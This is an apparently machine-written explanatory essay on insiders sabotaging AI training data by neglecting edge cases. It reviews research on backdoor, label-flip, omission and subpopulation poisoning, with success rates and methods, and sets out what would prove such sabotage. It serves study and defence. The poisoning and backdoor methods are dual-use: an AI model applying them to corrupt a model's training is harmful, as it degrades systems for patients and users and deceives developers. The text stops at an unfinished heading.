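# Sabotage of AI training by insiders who neglect edge cases, and the evidence on whether it works

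## Who shapes training data, and what would count as proof of sabotage

AI models learn from text, images, recordings and many human judgments about what a good answer looks like. Anyone whose job is to produce this training data could in principle spoil it. Here, an *insider* is anyone with legitimate access to the making of a model, including the developer's employees, contractors, hired experts and *annotators*, whom companies pay to label data, write example answers or rank a model's answers. *Edge cases* are inputs that are rare in the data but can occur in use, and that the usual rule handles badly. An insider who wanted to do damage unnoticed would have good reason to target them and leave the common cases alone, because a model can fail on nearly all edge cases and still score well overall.

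People who are tired, badly briefed or honestly mistaken also neglect edge cases, so neglect alone doesn't prove sabotage. There are two questions to answer: whether anyone has neglected edge cases on purpose, and whether doing so made a model worse. Evidence on one question is often not evidence on the other.

### Where people enter the making of a model

The simplest kind of data work is labelling, in which a person records, for example, whether a medical scan shows a tumour. Labelled scans can help a system detect cancer, and UCLA Anderson Review uses the common term for such data, "ground truth". During training, software compares the model's prediction with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The software has no other information about the patient, so it treats a wrong label as correct. Generative systems also need people to sort and annotate material before they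 can learn from it. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a model learning to write autopsy reports.

Chatbots are trained in several stages, and people matter more in the later ones. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it gathered from the internet and only partly vetted. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, annotators write questions that a user might ask, along with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Developers then collect *preference data*, which are pairs of model answers in which an annotator has marked the one they judged better. Developers use these marks to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers, and its scores guide further training of the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

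In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that fine-tuning datasets are easier to influence than pre-training text because they are much smaller and more focused. The reward model adds some further leverage, since it is trained on a limited number of human ratings and then scores many answers that no person has seen.

More recently, developers have relied on *rubrics*, written lists of criteria that a person or another model uses to score an answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the people who train AI, explains why. Software can check automatically whether code runs, so models could get good at programming by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what makes one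 good. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this work to designing the bar exam that lawyers take. Other contractors use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at small tasks such as drafting a legal brief, according to Fortune (2026).

Developers can use the same rubric to train a model and to evaluate it. If the rubric's author leaves out a criterion for some rare situation, training won't reward the model for handling that situation well, and the evaluation won't show the omission.

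Labelling guidelines tell annotators how to label items and what to do when they are unsure. A gap in the guidelines affects every annotator who follows them, while one annotator's slip affects only one item. The people who write the guidelines are therefore important insiders, though discussions of "malicious annotators" tend to overlook them.

### Who does the work

The fullest account of the American data workforce is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity announced in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). It draws on a survey of 160 data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Respondents had job titles such as search quality rater, content writer and LLM evaluator (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots). They worked for 28 vendors, which supply data and labour to the big technology companies,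 and in some cases for a vendor's subcontractor. Their median time with their current employer was one year, so the person who labelled the relevant data may well have left by the time a fault shows up in a finished model.

A better-paid tier has emerged alongside these workers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs to teach and grade models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that this tier also includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

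AWU-CWA and TechEquity estimate that "likely tens of thousands" of people do this work, but say the public data are too thin for an exact count. That estimate now looks low. Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers, told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four fifths of them in the United States. In August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Both figures come from Mercor and may be overstated, but even much lower ones would leave little room in the estimate for workers at all the other vendors. Demand is still growing, and Mercor wants Chinese model developers among its clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. None of these numbers shows how much of a model's training depends on human judgment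 rather than automatic checks or grading by other models.

### Data poisoning and its usual kinds

*Data poisoning* means deliberately changing training data so that the trained model behaves differently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts the attacks into three categories. To illustrate all three, suppose a developer hires a radiologist to label scans for a model that will look for tumours.

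- **Indiscriminate poisoning** aims at general degradation. The radiologist labels scans at random, and the model gets worse at everything. The developer is likely to notice at the first proper test.
- **Targeted poisoning** aims at errors on chosen inputs. The radiologist labels everything correctly except for one rare tumour type.
- **Backdoor poisoning** plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The radiologist adds scans with a small mark in one corner and labels them all healthy. The model then works normally until it meets a scan with that mark.

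Edge-case sabotage is usually targeted. Often it is what Hershkovitz and others call subpopulation poisoning, where the attacker targets a whole group of similar inputs, such as one demographic group, and leaves the overall test results intact. It needs no secret trigger, so any patient with the rare tumour will encounter the fault, whether or not the saboteur is present.

The standard notation for data poisoning fits sabotage by omission poorly. Cinà and colleagues write the poisoned training set as D′ = D ∪ Dₚ, where D is the set of clean examples and Dₚ the set of poisoning examples, and they use p for the percentage of data that is poisoned. If an insider only leaves scans out, Dₚ is empty and p is zero. The developer receives D minus the missing scans, and every remaining example is correctly labelled. Researchers have studied omission formally, but a reader who judges danger by the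 percentage poisoned will miss it.

How much the attacker knows also matters. Many experiments assume what Cinà and colleagues call a white-box attacker, who has complete knowledge of the system. They note that this is a worst case and not always realistic. A typical annotator sees a queue of tasks but not the rest of the data, the model's design or the tests it will face, so white-box experiments probably overstate what an annotator could do. An engineer inside the developer would come closer to having complete knowledge.

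Cinà and colleagues say poisoning has already been carried out in practice. Their examples include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive language from its users, and extremists who submitted falsely tagged pictures to corrupt Google's image search. In both examples, the people responsible were members of the public. Hershkovitz devotes a section to insiders and dishonest annotators, but none of the study's four main cases centers on one. Those cases are Tay, the manipulation of Wikipedia and of an image collection called LAION, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a research exercise on dosing the drug warfarin. Hershkovitz writes that attacks on deployed language models "remain largely theoretical".

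The same study suggests that coordinated bad actors making up 3% to 5% of annotators could significantly alter a model's behaviour. That figure deserves caution because Hershkovitz derives it partly from research on careless survey-takers, and nobody measured it in a working data pipeline.

### Three ways to neglect an edge case

The radiologist could pass over the rare tumour in more than one way, and the method affects what the model learns and what anyone could later find.

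One way to sabotage training data is to **mislabel** an example, as when a radiologist records "no tumour" for a scan that shows one. The model then learns a false rule from this *label flip*. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, describe the equivalent for a chatbot: an annotator reverses the comparison marks on particular prompts, so that the worse answer counts as the better one. A label flip leaves evidence, because a second expert can open the same scan and disagree.

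The radiologist could also skip the scan, leaving it unlabelled or setting it aside as unreadable, so that there is no false example to find. Abbas and colleagues class this as an insider or supply-chain threat and give the example of a participant in a joint legal project who withholds every document about one statute. They expect the resulting model to be more ignorant than wrong, with more "I don't know" answers and more errors on that topic. They did not test this; their own experiments add toxic examples to the data. Their prediction also suits a chatbot better than a scan reader. A model that has to choose between fixed labels has no "I don't know" option, and will put the unfamiliar tumour into whichever category it most resembles. If that category is "healthy", the patient is no better off than if the scan had been given a false label.

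The least noticeable option for an insider is to treat an edge case as an ordinary one. Suppose a labelling form offers only "tumour" and "no tumour", and a radiologist sees a rare type of tumour that looks different and needs different treatment. The radiologist ticks "tumour" and doesn't mention the difference, so the model learns to group this type with common tumours. The label is correct, so a reviewer who checks it against the form will find no error, even though a conscientious expert would have raised the problem.

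### The same record, four explanations

Suppose the developer discovers that the model misses this tumour, checks the radiologist's batch, and finds that none of the scans in it has the right diagnosis. Malice would explain this, but so would haste, poor guidelines or an honest difference of opinion, and what is known about data work makes the other three explanations quite plausible.

Skipping tasks can be a method of sabotage, but it is also a normal way for workers to get through a shift. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks for this reason at least once in a while, and a third did so frequently every week. One worker described getting five minutes to check a video that might run for three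 hours. People under time pressure probably skip mostly long, odd or difficult tasks, which are the ones that contain edge cases.

Guidelines and training also contribute to the neglect of edge cases. Only 13% of respondents said they never got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A worker at the vendor Telus reported that training covered "garden-variety" tasks and nothing complicated. Another, at GlobalLogic, had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers to be rated. Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised material on to someone with the right expertise. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater who does so is following the client's instructions in treating an unusual case as an ordinary one.

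The union's survey reached workers through social media and their own networks, so it may well over-represent the dissatisfied, and its percentages are rough. But the argument depends only on innocent neglect being common, which would still be true after a large correction. Hershkovitz cites separate research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, and adds that these were not necessarily malicious. If bad work is anything like that common, a bad batch is weak evidence of malicious intent.

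Honest disagreement is even harder to rule out. Two competent radiologists may disagree over whether a scan shows the rare type or an odd-looking example of a common one. If the developer's reference answer came from the second radiologist, the first will appear to have made an error. Quality scores don't necessarily show who was right. A business expert who used to work for the platform Outlier told the interviewers about being marked down by someone without that expertise, and said that managers often recommended doing more tasks to raise the average instead of a proper appeal.

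Intent would be more likely if the radiologist got every other difficult diagnosis right and failed only on this one, across many batches and under clear instructions, because haste would then be a poor explanation. But a gap in the radiologist's medical training would produce much the same pattern. Proving sabotage requires evidence about the person, such as messages, a plan, or a stated motive.

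### Four questions of proof

To show that an insider changed a model's behaviour by spoiling its data, someone would need to answer yes to four questions:

1. Did an insider degrade data on purpose?
2. Did the developer train a model on that data?
3. Did the model's behaviour change, measured against a comparison?
4. Does the change trace back to that data, and not to something else?

Bad labels may never be used in training, because reviewers may throw them out, other annotators may outvote them, or the project may end before training starts.

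The third needs a fair comparison, ideally with the same model trained the same way on honest labels, and a test that includes the rare tumour. If the radiologist also labelled the test scans, the model's errors will match the test labels and be scored as correct. The fourth is needed because models change between versions for many reasons. Developers add data and alter settings, and even two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

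Experiments provide strong evidence on the last three questions. Researchers spoil the data themselves, train one model with it and one without, and measure the difference. But because the researchers play the insider's part, the results don't show whether a real insider has done this, or whether the spoiled data would have got past a vendor's reviewers. Scale is another limitation. Abbas and colleagues, for instance, report mainly on models with one and three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fine-tuned on at most about 15,000 ordinary examples, which is tiny by a leading developer's standards.

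Incident reports are generally better evidence of what a person did than of how it affected the model. An employer can draw on access logs, messages and interviews, and a court can test that evidence, so a good report may establish what the person did and why. It may also show that the data or code went into training. It will rarely include a comparison model, since few companies would pay for a second training run just to measure the damage. Employers are also not neutral, and may prefer to blame a person for a fault in the process or to play down the harm.

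A confession helps answer only the first question, and it could be a boast. The person confessing usually doesn't know what happened to the work afterward. 凤凰网 describes a Mercor contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, who wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria along with several hundred others. Her work then went to other reviewers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. A saboteur in her position could truthfully confess to writing bad answers without knowing whether any model had trained on them.

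## Experiments that leave training examples out

Leaving examples out of a data set can change a model's answers even when every remaining example is correct. Researchers changed a small classifier's answer to one chosen input by deleting a handful of examples, and developers changed language models' answers by filtering out a whole subject. In both cases, the people deleting the data could see all of it, which few annotators can.

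### Changing one answer by deletion

*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can delete a classifier's labelled training examples but can't add or relabel any. The attacker picks one input from outside the training set that the classifier currently gets right. Without altering that input, the attacker tries to make the classifier put it in a different class while keeping overall accuracy almost unchanged.

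In every experiment the attacker could delete at most √n of the n training examples. That allows 20 deletions from a set of 400 (5%), but only 223 from a set of 50,000 (less than 0.5%). The researchers chose this cap, and it doesn't mark a point at which deletion starts to work.

The mechanism is easy to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new scan by majority vote among the five most similar scans in its training data. Suppose a patient has a rare malignant tumour, and the seven most similar training scans have the labels below.

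| Similarity rank | Label | Vote with every scan present | Vote with two scans missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | malignant | malignant | (missing) |
| 2 | benign | benign | benign |
| 3 | malignant | malignant | (missing) |
| 4 | malignant | malignant | malignant |
| 5 | benign | benign | benign |
| 6 | benign | no vote | benign |
| 7 | benign | no vote | benign |

With every scan present, "malignant" wins by three votes to two. If the scans at ranks 1 and 3 are left out of the data set, those at ranks 6 and 7 vote in their place, and "benign" wins by four to one, so the patient gets the wrong answer even though every label is correct. Leaving out either one alone would also have changed the result, to three to two for "benign".

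For a common tumour, the same deletion would probably do nothing. The data would contain many similar malignant scans, so the replacements at ranks 6 and 7 would be malignant too.

Barash and colleagues prove a more general version of this for any learner that meets a standard guarantee of accuracy. Call the two possible labels −1 and +1, and suppose the target's true label is −1. Draw a ball around the target, meaning all inputs within some distance of it. Suppose that +1 inputs inside the ball make up more than a share γ of all inputs, and that −1 inputs inside the ball make up less than a share γ′. The attacker deletes the −1 examples in the ball, so the learner trains on data in which everything near the target is a +1. Let e be the highest error rate that the guarantee allows, and suppose that γ is larger than e. Then, with high probability:

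- the trained model gives the label +1 to inputs in the ball that make up at least γ − e of all inputs
- the model's error rate on real inputs, including the kind that the attacker deleted, is at most e + γ′.

If γ is 3%, γ′ is 0.1% and e is 1%, the model will output +1 for roughly two thirds of the ball or more, while its overall error rate stays at or below 1.1%. Because the model makes few mistakes on its training data, it has to learn that the ball is mostly +1. The −1 cases it now gets wrong are too rare to raise that rate much.

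These conditions describe edge cases well, since edge cases are often small groups of exceptions in a region where the usual rule holds. Using an accurate learner doesn't prevent the attack, because the proof relies on the learner being accurate. But the theorem guarantees success only on a large part of the ball, which may not include the target. It also assumes that the attacker deletes every −1 example in the ball, however many there are.

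The experiments, which do keep to the cap, used four datasets: artificial points on a plane, images of handwritten digits (MNIST), film reviews marked positive or negative (IMDB), and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). In the main digit experiment, the researchers trained a model on 200 images of each of two digits. They picked a new image that the model classified correctly, deleted 20 training examples, trained again and checked whether the answer had changed. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of attack and model.

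The table gives the best success rates in the paper's main results. In the "known" column, the attacker knows exactly how the victim model is set up. In the "unknown" column, the attacker doesn't, though they may know its general type.

| Data | Victim model | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes | small neural network | 100% | 45% |
| Digits, three classes | small neural network | 100% | 69% |
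| Digits, two classes | naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 100% | 80% |
| Artificial points | small neural network | 88% | 65% |
| Artificial points | support vector machine (separates classes with a line) | 87% | 48% |
| Artificial points | decision tree | 85% | 90% |
| Artificial points | naive Bayes | 58% | 17% |
| Film reviews | neural network for text | 80% | not tested |
| Photographs, ten classes | three larger neural networks | not tested | 14% to 25% |

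Knowing the model helps most when the attacker searches for good deletions by trial and error. One such search always succeeded against the neural network on two digits, but only 27% of the time when the attacker practised on a network with 8 units per layer and the real one had 16. The 45% in the table comes from a cruder method that, as in the tumour example, deletes the training examples nearest to the target, except those that already carry the wrong label the attacker wants.

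The tests on photographs come closest to a modern system, and in them the attack succeeded at most a quarter of the time. It still did better than the methods in an earlier benchmark, whose success rate averaged 8.5% on two of the same three networks.

Even in the cases listed in the "unknown" column, the attacker can read the entire data set. One trial-and-error method in the paper retrains the model with each example left out in turn, makes the deletion that helps the attacker most, and then repeats the process. Choosing 20 deletions from 400 examples this way takes nearly 8,000 training runs, which an annotator with access only to a task queue could not carry out.

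Barash and colleagues report that overall accuracy barely changed in any experiment, so a developer who monitored only overall accuracy would have had no warning. They concede that leaving examples out may be detectable when the size of the data set is known. This matters for paid annotation, because a hospital that sends out 400 scans knows how many should come back.

*Datamodels* (2022) estimates how many training images would have to be removed to overturn a model's prediction, using 300 random test photographs from CIFAR-10. For about half of the photographs, removing 250 or fewer specific training images would lead to a wrong answer, and for over a quarter, removing fewer than 100 would be enough. The training set has 50,000 images, so Barash's cap would allow 223 deletions, close to the number needed for half the photographs.

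Results for text are more mixed. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) searched for sets of training examples whose removal would flip a simple linear classifier's prediction. They found such a set for about four in five film reviews, but for only about one in ten student essays in a grading task. Their method is approximate, so failing to find a set for an essay doesn't prove that none exists.

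When it did find a set, removing tens of examples was often enough. In one case, the model wrongly called a positive film review negative, and deleting a single negative training review with similar wording would have corrected the answer.

### Why rare cases depend on so few examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) sought to explain why accurate models memorise unusual examples, and even mislabelled ones. The explanation also shows where leaving examples out does the most harm.

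Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, or groups of similar inputs. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, some photographed close up and others in foliage or against the sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, and the rare ones form the *long tail*. A data set drawn from such a mixture will contain only one example of some groups and none of others. Feldman assumes that a model may not predict well on a group until it has trained on at least one example from it. If the data contain only one, the model's accuracy on the whole group depends on that example.

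How much this matters in use depends on how common the group really is. Let α be a group's true frequency. If a group has turned up exactly once in n examples, its expected frequency is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is an average over the frequencies that groups might have. The term α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is there because it is proportional to the chance of drawing the group once and only once.

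Feldman calculates this for a Zipf distribution, a long-tailed pattern in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Losing one such example would therefore cause about one extra error in every 100,000 predictions, and a test with 10,000 questions would most likely contain no member of the affected group. But a learner that fit none of these lone examples would be about seven percentage points less accurate than it could be.

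A learner can't tell from a single example whether it belongs to a rare but real group or is a one-off oddity. Feldman concludes that the learner has to memorise both kinds, because ignoring the oddities would mean ignoring useful rare cases as well. People who clean data have the same difficulty, so even an honest curator who deletes oddities will throw out some valuable rare examples. This lets a dishonest curator describe the same deletions as cleaning.

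This argument concerns an idealised model of data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the field, says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings carry over to typical data sets.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real image collections by measuring *influence*. The influence of a training example on a test input is the change in the probability of a correct answer when that one example is removed:

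influence = P(correct, trained on all the data) − P(correct, trained on all the data except that example)

The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the network's starting values. If a network recognises a certain bee in 90% of training runs with the example and 50% without it, the example's influence is 0.4.

Directly measuring the effect of leaving out each of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with each example to those trained without it. They then looked for test images on which a single memorised training image had an influence of at least 0.15.

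| Collection | Test images that depend this strongly on a training image | Of these, images that depend on only one |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most of the dependent images depended on only one training example each, as the long-tail argument predicts. The digits have few such cases because they vary little and the full collection has many examples of each. By contrast, the models behind Barash's perfect score on digits had only 200 examples of each digit to learn from.

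Feldman and Zhang also deleted the training images that 888 CIFAR-100 test images depended on, and compared networks trained with and without them across 100 runs. Accuracy on the dependent test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.06% to 73.52%. The dependent images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

So omission can badly damage rare cases and leave the rest almost untouched. But the experiment probably overstates what a saboteur could do. Feldman and Zhang chose their deletions after training thousands of networks and testing them on the same images they later used to measure the damage. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are accidents of how people assembled the collection. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and these mostly linked different pictures that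 looked alike. A developer might also notice a drop of 2.5 points.

Different network designs largely agreed on which examples mattered, so an insider wouldn't have to know the exact design. But when Feldman and Zhang took a network that had already trained on all the data and retrained only its last layer on random subsets, the number of strongly memorised examples fell from 18,099 to 38. Once a network has learned from an example, leaving that example out of a later, lighter round of training may matter very little. That would weaken omissions by annotators, who mostly contribute to the later stages of a chatbot's training.

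Rare groups depend on few examples, so they are also vulnerable to false labels. Investigators can measure the influence of individual training examples to trace a fault back to whoever supplied the data.

### Leaving a subject out of a language model

In the largest omission experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the safety of models that anyone can download by leaving out training text about biology that might help someone build a weapon. They removed this text before training because earlier safeguards, added after training, tended to fail once a user trained the model a little further. The experiment was unrelated to sabotage, and the researchers published what they had done.

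The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the model with the strongest filter, they listed 6,178 technical terms and dropped any document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more scientific text. They used some of the remaining text twice so that the filtered model trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

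| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Weapons-related biology, without seeing the choices together | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.44% | 75.73% |
| Guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.08% | 47.29% |
| Continuing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 55.75% | 55.90% |

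Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The filtered model did about that well on the harder one, so it had no measurable knowledge left. It stayed above chance on the multiple-choice test, perhaps because a model can rule out some answers without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without reading them. Scores on the general tests hardly changed, so anyone who relied on them would have missed the gap in biology knowledge.

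The gap was also hard to close. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in up to 10,000 steps, and the models were far more resistant to relearning it than models with safeguards added after pre-training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the knowledge. A gap from pre-training can therefore survive later training on other subjects, and a developer who never tests the missing subject may not discover it.

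The filtered models still did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A chatbot with a search tool might therefore seem well informed about a subject that was missing from its training.

The team also had another model write misleading versions of the biology papers, and mixed these into the final stage of training. The fabricated papers gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

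Removing toxic language from training text has not reliably made models harder to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but works poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, leaving out data could more easily make a model ignorant of a rare disease than make it toxic.

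*Deep Ignorance* includes a matching model trained on the full data, a comparison that incident reports usually lack. It shows convincingly that leaving out data changed behaviour, but only for fairly small models that had no chatbot training and were tested mainly on multiple-choice questions. Such comparisons are also expensive. The computing contract for the project's pre-training runs was $476,000.

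Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, dropping either whole documents or only the medical tokens inside them. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth after document filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The effect grew with model size, which suggests that larger models don't simply make up for what is missing.

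Abbas and colleagues predicted that a model with missing data would more often say "I don't know". When Rathi and Radford asked their models common health questions, the filtered ones instead tended to produce confident nonsense or repeat themselves. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The researchers could teach models to decline medical questions, and this worked better after token removal than on an unfiltered model. But it took extra training, which a developer who didn't know about the gap would have no reason to provide.

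Leaving data out is only a limited way to keep a model ignorant. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge during pre-training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times more medical text than one trained with filtering alone. Pushing a model away from knowledge requires control of the training run, so an insider who can only withhold data leaves a gap that is comparatively easy to repair.

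Developers of biological models already leave some data out when they train models for release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The paper's own experiments vary the size of a protein model and how strictly its training data is filtered, and measure how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability.

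*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) found that leaving out training examples affected a safety classifier, a model that screens for dangerous requests.

### Whether an annotator could do the same

An annotator usually handles only a small share of the data, and that changes the odds a great deal.

Suppose a data set contains ten scans of a rare tumour, and the developer assigns scans to annotators at random. An annotator who labels 2% of the data would receive 0.2 of the ten on average, so most likely none. Even a coordinated group that labels 5%, the upper end of Hershkovitz's estimate for a dangerous number of bad annotators, would receive half a scan on average and have practically no chance of receiving all ten. The group could do real damage only where the model's performance on a whole category of cases depends on a single example, and it would have a one-in-twenty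 chance of receiving that example. The annotators would also have to recognise the example's importance without seeing the rest of the data.

That protection depends on assigning examples at random, and developers often have good reasons not to. A vendor that wants accurate labels may send every suspected rare tumour to the one radiologist who knows the disease. That radiologist then handles nearly all the examples that matter for the disease, and can identify them without special knowledge of the model. Sending hard cases to experts makes honest labelling more accurate, but it also makes each expert's omissions more damaging.

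An annotator who skips an example may not keep it out of the training data. If the developer collects several labels for each example, the other annotators' labels remain. A skipped task may also go back into the queue, where somebody else completes it. Omission works only if the example is left out of the training data entirely, as it was in the experiments.

For language models, the biggest obstacle to this kind of sabotage is probably that the model can learn the missing material from other sources. O'Brien and colleagues had to search the entire training collection and remove tens of millions of documents to produce a gap in the model's knowledge. A lawyer who declines to write example answers about one statute leaves the statute itself, and any published commentary on it, in the pre-training text.

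A model can learn from the few examples that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They also deliberately worsened their own filter by reversing some of its decisions at random, and found that even a small rise in its error rate made it much less effective. A single annotator who withholds material is in effect a filter that misses nearly everything. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend towards filtering having stronger effects in larger models could reverse if very capable models learn from the few samples that remain.

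Other sources help less when the knowledge isn't public. A hospital's scans of a rare disease may exist nowhere else, and a developer's view of how a chatbot should handle an unusual request won't be in text from the internet. Work by a specialist on such material most closely matches the small-classifier experiments, where the model learned only from the data set.

People who decide what enters the data set can affect far more of it than people who label it. In some versions of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, a second model scored each suspect document, and the pipeline discarded those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the documents in the final training stage, while a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%. By changing the threshold, an engineer could withhold more text in a minute than an annotator could in a career, though none of these experiments tested whether colleagues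 would notice.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety techniques, points out that filtering or altering public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. An insider who curates a widely used public data set could therefore leave the same gap in other companies' models.

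## Experiments that mislabel rare groups of examples

Adding mislabelled examples amounting to about 0.5% of a training set can ruin a classifier's accuracy on one small group of inputs while barely affecting the rest. The percentage is low only because the group is small. Within the group, wrong labels have to be roughly as common as right ones, which is much harder for an annotator to achieve.

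### Adding wrong labels to one group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who can add examples to a training set but can't change or delete existing ones. The attacker has never seen the training set and works from a separate collection of the same kind of data. In most of the tests, the attacker also knows the design of the victim's network, but not its trained parameters.

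The attacker first chooses a group in one of two ways. *FeatureMatch* uses existing descriptions of the data, such as the age and race of the person in a photograph, and selects every example that fits a given description. With *ClusterMatch*, which needs no such descriptions, the attacker trains a network on the separate collection and sorts the examples into 100 clusters by how similarly the network represents them internally. These clusters only partly match categories that a person would name. One cluster of faces consisted mainly of older white men.

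Next, the attacker takes examples of the chosen group from the separate collection, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues tried adding 0.5, 1 and 2 mislabeled examples for every example of the group already in the training set.

To measure the effect, they trained one model on the clean data and another on the data with the additions, and compared them on new test examples:

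target damage = error rate inside the group after the attack − error rate inside the group before it

collateral damage = error rate outside the group after the attack − error rate outside the group before it

As with omission, overall accuracy alone would barely show the damage to a small group.

The table shows results for the larger networks when the attacker used ClusterMatch and added one mislabeled example for each example already in the group. Damage is in percentage points.

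| Task | Training examples | Target damage, worst-hit group | Target damage, average of the five worst-hit groups | Collateral damage, average for the same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 25,000 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Telling men's faces from women's (UTKFace) | 7,000 | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Positive and negative film reviews (IMDB) | 12,500 | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

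Jagielski and colleagues report that adding 126 examples, or 0.5% of the 25,000 training images, produced an error rate of 74% for the worst-hit group of photographs. For the worst-hit group of faces, 29 examples, or 0.4% of the 7,000 training images, raised the error rate by 50 percentage points. Film reviews were harder to attack, but the damage to the worst-hit group rose to 50.6 points when there were twice as many wrong examples as right ones.

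These figures come from the most successful of many attacks, so they overstate what an attacker could expect from a group chosen in advance. Some of the groups are also tiny. A group with 29 training faces would have about 25 test faces, so a rise of 50 points means the model got roughly a dozen more faces wrong.

A saboteur who wanted to harm particular people would need something like FeatureMatch, which usually did less damage than targeting clusters. With a smaller face model and twice as many mislabeled examples as correct ones, accuracy fell by an average of 19.2 points for the five worst-hit demographic groups, compared with 33.5 points for the five worst-hit clusters. In a separate test, a model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

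Knowing the victim's network also made a large difference. When the attacker used a different network to form the photograph clusters, average damage to the five worst-hit groups fell from 61.6 points to 15.7. Jagielski and colleagues still consider the attack effective at that level. The lower figure is the better guide to the damage a contractor could do without knowing anything about the developer's model.

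### Why automatic defences can fail

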